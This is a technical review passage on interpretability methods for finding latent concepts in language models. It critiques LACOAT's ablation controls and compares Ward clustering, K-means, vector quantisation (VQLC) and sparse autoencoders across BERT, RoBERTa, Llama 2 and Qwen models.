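The main problem with LACOAT's ablation results is that the final-layer vectors are already grouped by class. In RoBERTa's final layer, 380 of the 400 clusters for film reviews were each tied to a single class. For more than 99% of sentences, the vector that mattered most to the prediction was in a cluster of the predicted class. Removing the mean of a positive cluster may therefore remove what all favourable reviews have in common, and provide little evidence about the narrower concept that distinguishes this cluster from other positive ones.

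Suppose a cluster of reviews that praise the acting has its mean at (4, 1) and a cluster that praises the plot has its mean at (4, −1), where the first number is sentiment. For a review at (4, 1) that praises the acting, projecting out the acting cluster's mean leaves (0, 0), so the classifier has no information about the review. This doesn't show that the model relied on praise for the acting, because projecting out the plot cluster's mean leaves about (0.47, 1.88), which reduces the sentiment by 88% even though the review doesn't praise the plot.

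Yu and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happens in real models. They used projection to remove the means of LACOAT's clusters from the final layer, and measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction changed. The changes were very close to 0.50 with two classes and 0.75 with four, which is how much confidence a classifier would lose if it went from complete certainty to an even guess.

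| Task | Classes | Change from certainty to an even guess | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 0.50 | 0.502 | 0.484 |
| Toxic comments | 2 | 0.50 | 0.480 | 0.481 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.75 | 0.748 | 0.722 |

The most natural explanation is that removing the cluster's mean removes nearly all the evidence for the class. If so, the scores are close to their maximum for these models, and a high score is weak evidence that the clustering found the right concept.

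Confidence changed much less in two newer models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, by 0.026 to 0.196. Yu and colleagues gave these models instructions without fine-tuning them, so their vectors are probably grouped less strongly by class. The models also differ from BERT in size and design. A small change in confidence can still reverse a close decision. In Llama 2, 35% of predictions about news topics changed, although confidence changed by only 0.026.

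LACOAT's result for natural language inference is harder to explain by class, because it shows that a cluster can be tied to a class without its mean having much effect on the prediction. In RoBERTa's final layer, 82% of clusters were tied to a single class, but subtracting a cluster's mean changed only 8.83% of predictions. The researchers suspect that the relevant information is spread over several concepts, because the task requires reasoning about two sentences.

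### The controls that matter

Random vectors are a weak control because almost any meaningful direction will have a larger effect. In a space of 768 dimensions, projecting out a random direction removes on average 1/768 of a vector's squared length, or about 0.13%, whereas projecting out the cluster's mean removes about 90% (0.95²) if the vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that mean.

LACOAT's random vectors have the same problem, even though they are as long as the cluster's mean. A random vector usually has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04, positive or negative, with the direction that separates the classes, so subtracting it barely moves the marker's vector towards the other class. The near-zero effect shows that arbitrary changes of that size hardly affect RoBERTa's predictions, but it doesn't show that those predictions depend on the particular concept.

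The wrong cluster is a much better control. LACOAT's experiment didn't include one, and Yu and colleagues instead compared different ways of finding concepts. Garg and colleagues tested both a random direction and a direction their method had learned that applied only to other words. Removing the direction that applied to the word itself reduced accuracy more in eight of nine settings.

This is the best evidence that the choice of concept matters, but it concerns a newer method, not hierarchical clusters. Garg and colleagues also picked the other direction at random, so it may have belonged to the opposite class. They measured the accuracy of a newly trained probe, not the model's own predictions.

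A stricter experiment would compare removing the right cluster's mean with removing the mean of another cluster from the same class. If both removals changed the same predictions, the class would explain the effect. Researchers could also remove only what distinguishes a cluster from the rest of its class. In the example above, the average of the two positive means is (4, 0), so the acting cluster differs from it by (0, 1). Projecting that difference out of the review at (4, 1) leaves (4, 0), which keeps the sentiment intact. If a real model's prediction changed after this kind of removal, the narrower concept would be a much more likely cause.

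None of these ablation experiments tested the concepts that annotators found in BERT before fine-tuning, such as percentages and sums of money. To test those two, one could hide *percent* in "9.6 percent" and have BERT predict it, before and after shifting the vector for *9.6* in an earlier layer. The shift would be the mean of the money cluster minus the mean of the percentage cluster. If it made *million* more likely and *percent* less likely, and shifts towards unrelated clusters had no such effect, that would be good evidence that BERT uses the distinction between percentages and money.

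## K-means, vector quantisation and sparse dictionaries as alternatives

Hierarchical clustering needs so much memory that Dalvi and colleagues could use only about 4% of their news text, so later researchers used methods that need much less memory. K-means and vector quantisation still put each token in exactly one group. Sparse dictionaries represent a token's vector as a sum of several directions, so each concept is a direction rather than a group of tokens.

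### How K-means works

K-means starts with K points, called centres, and repeats two steps:

1. Assign every vector to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it.

K-means stops when no vector changes cluster. Neither assigning vectors to their nearest centroids nor recomputing the centroids can increase the total spread within clusters, which Ward's criterion is also meant to keep low. Unlike Ward clustering, which never undoes a merge, K-means can move a token out of a cluster at any point.

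Six invented points lie on a line at 0, 1, 5, 9, 12 and 14. Ward clustering joins 0 with 1, then 12 with 14, then 5 with 9. Merging {5, 9} with {12, 14} would add 36 to the total spread (the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster means), and merging it with {0, 1} would add 42.25, so {5, 9} joins {12, 14}. At K = 2, the clusters are {0, 1} and {5, 9, 12, 14}, with means at 0.5 and 10 and a total spread of 46.5.

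The point at 5 is now closer to the other cluster's mean than to its own, but Ward clustering can't move it. K-means, starting from the same two means, moves it to the left-hand cluster. The means shift to 2 and 11.67, the total spread falls to 26.67, and no more points change cluster.

K-means can stop at a poor solution if its starting centres are badly placed, so researchers usually run it several times and keep the result with the lowest spread within clusters. Its advantage is that it compares tokens only with centres. For 245,000 tokens and 600 clusters, each round requires 147 million distances, compared with about 30 billion for all pairs of tokens.

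### Testing K-means on larger samples

*Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) compares K-means with Ward clustering and with a compromise called the Leaders algorithm. Leaders goes through the tokens once and groups each token with an earlier one if the two are within a set distance. It replaces each group with its mean, and Ward clustering then merges the means. The resulting clusters depend on the order of the tokens and on the distance chosen.

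To compare the algorithms, the researchers needed vectors for which they knew roughly what the groups should be. They fine-tuned BERT to predict parts of speech, semantic tags or CCG supertags, and divided the vectors of the training text into 600 clusters. The upper layers of such a model arrange words largely by tag, so a good algorithm should recover the tags. Hawasly and colleagues used two measures and averaged them for an overall score:

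alignment = clusters that match a tag / all clusters

coverage = tags that at least one cluster matches / all tags.

A cluster matched a tag if at least 95% of its words had that tag, and the researchers considered only clusters with more than five word types. Coverage adds information missing from the earlier studies, because 600 clusters of nouns would have perfect alignment while covering only one tag. But a single cluster of 20 adjectives can cover "adjective", so high coverage doesn't mean the clusters contain most of the adjectives.

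The table shows the results for parts of speech in BERT's final layer. The figures for computing resources are averages over the top three layers, and the times are total processor time.

| Method | Tokens | Alignment (%) | Coverage (%) | Memory (GB) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 245,000 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 450 | 13.8 |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2 | 60.0 | not reported | not reported |
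| Leaders, then Ward | 906,000 | 62.0 | 71.1 | 421 | 14.2 |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 13.6 | 9.0 |

On the same 245,000 tokens, K-means matched more clusters to tags than Ward clustering did, and covered as many tags. Its alignment was also higher on semantic tags (58.8% against 46.8%) and slightly higher on supertags (70.5% against 67.2%). With the full data, it covered 34 of what appear to be 45 part-of-speech tags, up from 27. Leaders clustering aligned better than K-means on supertags in layers 10 and 11, and the two were almost level on XLM-R.

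Hawasly and colleagues found that K-means produced more medium-sized clusters, with a median of 319 words, while Ward clustering produced more small ones and a longer tail of large ones, with a median of 275. They suggest that Ward clustering may be sensitive to outliers. Both methods look for clusters with low spread, which probably explains much of why K-means did no worse. K-means can also correct early mistakes.

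The size of K-means's lead is harder to interpret. If clusters too small to count stayed in the denominator of the alignment score, Ward clustering lost points for having more of them. The test also used models fine-tuned to separate the same tags the clusters were meant to match. Those tags are broad, and fine-tuning pulls words with the same tag together. The study doesn't show whether K-means would also separate percentages from sums of money in BERT before fine-tuning, where the groups are finer and probably less compact.

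A second experiment supports using more data, though less strongly than it seems to. Hawasly and colleagues clustered vectors from layer 20 of the language model Llama-2-7B, with and without words that occurred fewer than five times or more than 1,000 times. Dropping those words halved the data and reduced coverage from 55.6% to 28.9%. But the most frequent words in English are mostly articles, prepositions, pronouns and punctuation marks, so dropping them leaves some tags with few or no members for a cluster to match. Part of the fall would therefore have occurred however well the clustering worked. Using a random half of the tokens would have been a better comparison, because it would have reduced the data without changing the mix of words.

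The larger capacity also let the researchers cluster phrases of two to five words. In a BERT model trained on sentiment, K-means found many more phrases than hierarchical clustering. This could matter for film reviews, where a phrase such as "more than makes up for" expresses a judgement that its separate words do not.

### Why nearest centres work for K-means

K-means assigns every token to the nearest mean and did well, which seems to conflict with Dalvi and colleagues' failure to assign new tokens accurately this way.

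The two results measure different things. Dalvi and colleagues checked whether the nearest-mean rule could reproduce clusters already formed by Ward clustering. In the six-point example, the rule would put the point at 5 in the left-hand cluster and be marked wrong, even though this choice gives the lower spread. K-means defines its clusters by the nearest centre, so the rule reproduces them on the original data by definition. The earlier failure therefore shows that the rule and Ward clustering divide the space differently, but not which division is better.

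Irregular shapes can still cause problems for K-means, which may split a long, thin group of vectors into several clusters. Hawasly and colleagues' alignment measure wouldn't penalise this, because three clusters of adjectives count as three matches. The splitting would matter more to someone who wanted one cluster for all sea animals, or who counted clusters to estimate how many concepts a model has.

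### Latent states and learned codes

Another approach is to train a small network to choose the groups. In *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations*, Fu and Lapata (2022) learned 2,000 "latent states" from the final layer of BERT-uncased, without changing BERT. The network scores how well a word fits a state by taking the dot product of their vectors. It scores pairs of successive states in the same way, so unlike clustering, it models which states tend to follow one another. It learns state vectors that let a second network rebuild the sentence from its sequence of states.

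Fu and Lapata's most useful contribution here is a baseline that the clustering studies lack, in which the state vectors are random and fixed. They counted a state as matching a category if 90% of its occurrences belonged to that category. With learned vectors, 804 states matched a part of speech, compared with 392 with random vectors. For the concepts in BCN, the counts were 628 and 334. Learning the vectors roughly doubled the number of matches, but chance and the rest of the procedure could produce many of them.

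The advantage of learned vectors over random ones disappears when one counts word occurrences. With learned vectors, states that matched a part of speech covered 53.2% of occurrences, compared with 53.0% for random vectors. For BCN, the random version covered more (49.2% against 44.5%). Fu and Lapata attribute the random version's results to the power of the network that rebuilds the sentences. Frequent words probably contribute as well, since a state made up mostly of *the* will match "determiner" whatever its vector. The learned states seem better mainly at sorting less common words.

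Fu and Lapata also asked three graduate students to judge states that matched no existing category. The students found 122 of 144 such states interpretable, close to the share of clusters judged meaningful in Dalvi and colleagues' annotation. However, the human study included no random states for comparison, so it also lacks that control.

Garg and colleagues' cross-layer method, from June 2025, uses vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry, or code, in a learned list called a codebook. All tokens with the same code form a concept. In BERT and RoBERTa, the method replaces layer 8 vectors with codes from a codebook of 400 and trains a decoder to predict the layer 12 vectors from them. The aim is to find groupings that matter for what the model computes next. A feature that layers 8 to 12 merely pass along should also no longer appear as a separate concept in each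 layer.

During training, the method chooses a code at random from the five nearest, with closer ones more likely, so that more of the codes stay in use. Even so, for RoBERTa on film reviews, the use of the 400 codes was only as varied as equal use of 139 codes would be.

Some words get different codes in different contexts. When *entertainment* appeared in a negative film review, it got a code whose tokens came mostly (91%) from negative reviews, and when it appeared in a positive one, it got a code whose tokens came mostly (97%) from positive reviews. These codes resemble the clusters tied to one class that Durrani and colleagues found, and are evidence that the codes follow sentiment as well as word form.

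The decoder is a weak point in the argument that the codes capture what the later layers use. It receives the codes, but it can also draw on the original layer-8 vectors. Garg and colleagues include these vectors so that the decoder can handle low-level detail without using up codes. But with them, the decoder could predict layer 12 well even if the codes contained little, so good predictions alone don't show that the codes are informative.

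### How VQLC works

Yu and colleagues' Vector Quantized Latent Concepts (VQLC), published in February 2026 and revised that June, is simpler. It works within one layer, and its decoder receives only the code. VQLC trains an encoder, a codebook and the decoder while the language model stays fixed.

The encoder turns a token's vector h into a vector z of the same length:

z = LN(Ah + a + r(h)).

Here Ah + a is a learned linear transformation, and r(h) is a correction from a small network with 128 hidden units. LN is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector's values to a standard range. The linear part is meant to keep z close to the original vector, while the correction allows some reshaping.

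The codebook contains 400 vectors, or codes, e₁ to e₄₀₀. VQLC sets the first code to the encoded token farthest from the mean, then repeatedly adds the token farthest from all those already chosen, which spreads the starting codes widely. Each encoded token z gets the code e_j with the smallest squared distance ‖z − e_j‖². If z is (2, 1) and the codes are (2, 0) and (0, 3), the squared distances are 1 and 8, so the token gets the first code.

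VQLC updates each code using a running average of the encoded vectors assigned to it. For each code, it keeps a count n and a sum m of these vectors. After each batch of training data, it multiplies n and m by 0.99 and adds 0.01 times the batch's count and sum. The code is then m/n. Suppose a one-number code is at 2, with n = 10 and m = 20, and a batch assigns it five tokens that average 6. Then n becomes 9.95, m becomes 20.1, and the code moves to about 2.02. If a code receives no tokens for 100 steps, VQLC can move it to a token that is far from that token's assigned code.

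The decoder tries to recover the original vector from the code alone. If its attempt is ĥ, and e is the chosen code, the loss is

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 ‖z − e‖².

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pulls the encoder's output towards its code. If h is (3, 4) and the decoder returns (3, 3), the first term is 1. The squared distance to the code in the example above is also 1, which adds 0.25 to the loss after weighting, for a total of 1.25.

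Choosing the nearest code is a discrete step, so no gradient passes back through it to train the encoder. VQLC therefore computes the encoder's gradients as if this step left its output z unchanged. After training, it assigns every training token to a code again and averages the encoded vectors for each code. Each concept consists of that average and the list of tokens assigned to the code.

VQLC is close to K-means, despite its more complex machinery. The decoder receives one of 400 codes, so it can return only 400 different vectors. The best vector it could return for a code is the mean of the original vectors assigned to that code. With an ideal decoder, the reconstruction loss is therefore the total spread within groups, which K-means minimises directly. Any difference between the groups the two methods produce has to come from the encoder's reshaping of the space, the second term in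 the loss, or how each method searches.

### Memory, ablation and language-model judges

Yu and colleagues measured how much memory each method used to cluster film-review tokens from Qwen2.5, with each token represented by a vector of 2,048 numbers. For 500,000 tokens, VQLC used about 2.5 GB and K-means 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering used 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger samples. VQLC took about nine minutes to cluster the 500,000 tokens and K-means about seven, whereas hierarchical clustering took 3.5 hours for 100,000.

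VQLC's advantage over hierarchical clustering is beyond doubt, but its advantage over K-means is less fundamental because K-means can process the vectors in small batches, as VQLC does. At four bytes per number, the 500,000 vectors alone take up about 4.1 GB, so VQLC can't have held them all in the measured memory at once. Yu and colleagues also measured graphics-card memory for VQLC and K-means but ordinary memory for hierarchical clustering, so the figures are better evidence of how each method scales than of how much memory it needs in total.

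The quality of the concepts was compared by removing each concept's direction with orthogonal projection and measuring the change in the model's confidence. A larger change was counted as better. LACOAT is the hierarchical method in this comparison.

| Model | Task | VQLC | K-means | LACOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | News topics | 0.749 | 0.504 | 0.748 |
| BERT | Film reviews | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.502 |
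| BERT | Toxic comments | 0.479 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
| RoBERTa | News topics | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 |
| RoBERTa | Toxic comments | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 | News topics | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Llama 2 | Film reviews | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Llama 2 | Toxic comments | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5 | News topics | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
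| Qwen2.5 | Film reviews | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Qwen2.5 | Toxic comments | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, the methods score almost the same in five of the six settings, where scores are already near the maximum and leave little room for one method to beat another. In the sixth, BERT on news topics, K-means falls behind. This result accounts for about two thirds of the gap between K-means and VQLC over the whole table. It may arise because the K-means baseline assigns test tokens to centres by cosine similarity, which can pick a different centre from the Euclidean distance that standard K-means uses to form clusters.

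VQLC's gains are clearer on Llama 2, where its scores are more than twice those of K-means on all three tasks and about 50% above LACOAT's on film reviews and toxic comments. On Qwen2.5, VQLC has a clear lead only on film reviews. A version with a linear encoder scored 0.078 in that setting, so the small non-linear network accounted for less than half of the improvement over K-means.

The test favours VQLC in some ways. Yu and colleagues report that 400 codes and a loss weight of 0.25 gave the best ablation scores for RoBERTa on news topics, one of the settings in the comparison, but they don't report a similar search for the K-means baseline. The gaps on RoBERTa are small enough for such tuning to matter, though it is unlikely to explain the results on Llama 2.

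It is also unclear exactly what VQLC removes. Yu and colleagues describe a concept's vector as an average of encoded vectors, but they project it out of the model's own vector. The two have the same number of dimensions, but a direction may not mean the same thing before and after the encoder. The large effects on BERT and RoBERTa suggest that the encoder changes the space only modestly in those models. Averaging the original vectors for each code would avoid the problem and make the comparison with K-means more direct.

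Yu and colleagues then had three language models (versions of Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek) rank the explanations, with 1 as the best rank, for 50 examples in each of the 12 settings. VQLC had the best average rank in eight settings, LACOAT in three and K-means in one. Some wins were narrow, such as on Qwen2.5's news topics, where VQLC averaged 2.00 and K-means 2.05.

None of the eight wins was on Llama 2, the model on which VQLC did best in the ablation test. On Llama 2's news topics, the judges strongly preferred K-means, with an average rank of 1.19 against 2.08 for VQLC, although removing K-means's concepts had the smallest effect. The judges agreed only weakly with one another in that setting. The two tests evidently measure different things, because a judge decides from a few words or sentences whether a concept fits the prediction, and a concept can fit well but have little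 effect on the model.

The judges also knew the model's prediction, which makes any group from the right class look plausible. The published prompt has a field for each method's name. Yu and colleagues shuffled the order of the explanations, but if they used the real names, the judges could have favoured a method that sounded newer.

### One group or a sum of directions

K-means and vector quantisation assign each token's vector to a single cluster. The vector for *9.6* in "9.6 percent" belongs only to the cluster of percentages, even though the token is also a decimal and may come from a sentence about share prices. Clustering can represent all of these properties only with a separate cluster for each combination, so ten independent yes-or-no properties would need 1,024 clusters.

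A sparse dictionary needs only ten directions for the same properties. It writes a vector as

x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_m d_m + ε,

where the d's are learned directions, the α's say how strongly each is present, and ε is a small remainder. The dictionary usually has more directions than the vector has numbers, but only a few α's are above zero for any one token. "Decimal", "percentage" and "finance" could each have a direction, and the vector for *9.6* could contain all three. Putting a token in a cluster is the extreme case in which a single α is 1 and all the others are 0.

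A sparse dictionary might separate properties that a single cluster combines. For example, Dalvi and colleagues found a cluster of hyphenated *anti-* and *pro-* words. A dictionary might give hyphenation and attitude separate directions, and one could then look for attitude words without hyphens.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to BERT in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, before the clustering studies appeared. They followed earlier work on static vectors, in which the vector for *apple* was a sum of parts for desserts, organisms, fruit and mobile technology, plus a remainder. They learned a similar dictionary for BERT's contextual representations and called its directions "transformer factors".

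They trained one dictionary on the vectors of all layers, so the same factor can be followed through the model. Clustering each layer separately does not link the clusters across layers. For every factor and layer, they averaged the 1,000 largest α values. In most cases this average changed smoothly from layer to layer, so factors seem to build up and fade gradually.

One factor responded to the word *left*. In the embedding layer, its strongest examples mixed "left his family" with "left hand" and "left wing". By layer 4, all the top examples used *left* as a verb meaning "departed". Yun and colleagues then used only this factor's coefficient, α, to distinguish the verb from other uses of *left* in sentences hand-labelled for part of speech. They reached an F1 score of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. The comparison favours the factor because its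 classifier handled only one word, but the result is still good evidence that a single direction can isolate one use of a word.

Other factors describe patterns that word clusters would probably miss. One responds to several adjectives in a row and becomes reliable by layer 8. Another responds to conversions between units, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". Clustering would group *entertaining* either with words of similar meaning or with words in the same kind of list, while a dictionary can represent both properties at once.

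Yun and colleagues interpreted each factor from its strongest examples, a practice Bolukbasi and colleagues warned about. A factor's top 1,000 examples may look consistent while its weaker ones don't. The test with *left* avoids this problem because it used all occurrences in the marked text, but the adjective and unit factors need a similar check.

Sparse dictionaries also have practical disadvantages. A reader can inspect a cluster as one list of words, but may have to interpret ten directions to understand one token. One intuitive concept can split across several directions. Garg and colleagues also cite work showing that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different features.

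### Comparing sparse autoencoders with clusters

Most recent work learns such dictionaries with sparse autoencoders. Yun and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem to find the α's for each vector. A sparse autoencoder learns to compute them in one step:

α = ReLU(Wx + b),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A second set of weights rebuilds the vector from α. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the α's, which keeps most of them at zero.

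Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with sparse autoencoders on a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B. For each token, they kept only the autoencoder feature with the highest value, and they grouped all tokens with the same top feature into one concept. They then removed the average vector of those tokens, as they did for VQLC.

| Task | VQLC, confidence change | Autoencoder, confidence change | VQLC, concepts | Autoencoder, concepts |
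|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.444 | 0.338 | 399 | 1,834 |
| Film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 398 | 601 |
| Toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 398 | 918 |

The comparison favours VQLC, which learned its codes from each task's training text, so the codes could specialise in what varies within film reviews or toxic comments. The autoencoders were ready-made for general use and had to represent everything the model might process. Keeping only the strongest feature for each token also removes the main advantage of a dictionary, its ability to use several features together. That feature may record something prominent but irrelevant to the task, such as the format of the prompt, while sentiment is the third or fourth strongest.

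Grouping tokens by their top five features doesn't solve this, because it treats every set of five as a separate concept. On news topics, it produced 176,251 concepts, most of which must have had very few tokens.

Yu and colleagues report a fairer comparison in an appendix. They set the active features to zero and rebuilt the vector from the rest. Removing the top five features produced a change of 0.327 on toxic comments, above VQLC's 0.304, although VQLC changed twice as many predictions (57% against 28%). VQLC still had more effect on news topics (0.444 against 0.207) and film reviews (0.296 against 0.062). On another model, Gemma 3, removing five autoencoder features had more effect than VQLC on news topics (0.229 against 0.180) and less on the other two tasks. Which method has more effect therefore depends on the model, the task and the removal method, and the 0.296 against 0.058 on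 film reviews is close to the most favourable case for VQLC.

Garg and colleagues came closer to a fair test by training their own sparse autoencoders on the same task data as their codes. Their tests included BERT and RoBERTa, for which the autoencoders had 24,576 features. One autoencoder rebuilt layer 8 from itself, and the other predicted layer 12 from layer 8. The table shows how often a probe still identified the right class after the researchers removed a concept's direction or, for the autoencoders, the directions of the ten most active features.

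| Model and task | Before removal (%) | Hierarchical clusters (%) | Cross-layer codes (%) | Autoencoder, one layer (%) | Autoencoder, cross-layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5 | 77.6 | 53.1 | 73.7 | 46.6 |
| BERT, toxic comments | 90.0 | 75.8 | 73.7 | 90.0 | 83.4 |
| BERT, news topics | 74.6 | 66.8 | 64.9 | 26.6 | 33.4 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8 | 62.7 | 5.9 | 22.2 | 43.6 |
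| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 91.2 | 56.3 | 61.3 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 72.8 | 38.8 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 32.8 |

Garg and colleagues treat lower probe accuracy after a removal as better. By that standard, their codes came first in five of 12 settings, including those on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Hierarchical clusters came first in three, a single-layer version of the codes in two, and each autoencoder in one. But accuracy far below chance doesn't indicate a clean removal. With four news topics, the probe would be right about 25% of the time if the topic had been cleanly erased. The single-layer autoencoder came very close to that on BERT, at 26.6%, but the codes brought accuracy down to 9.9% on RoBERTa.

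Removing ten directions gives the autoencoders an advantage over methods that remove one. With only one direction removed, the cross-layer autoencoder still reduced BERT's accuracy on news topics to 30.7%, far below the result for the codes. On film reviews, it reduced accuracy only to 68.8%, and needed several directions to have more effect than the codes. So BERT seems to represent the topic of a news story largely with one feature, and sentiment with several.

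The autoencoders had little or no effect on the toxic-comment task, or on any task with Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Garg and colleagues suspect that concepts in those two models are split across many features.

Another possible reason is that a cluster's mean includes the part that all vectors in the layer share. Garg and colleagues' autoencoders start with the average vector stored separately, so their features probably contain less of it. One could check this by subtracting the average of all vectors from each cluster's mean and removing only what remains. If the clusters' effect on Llama 2 then fell to the level of the autoencoders', the shared part would explain the difference. If it stayed large, the clusters would contain information about toxicity or sentiment that the autoencoders' strongest features lack.
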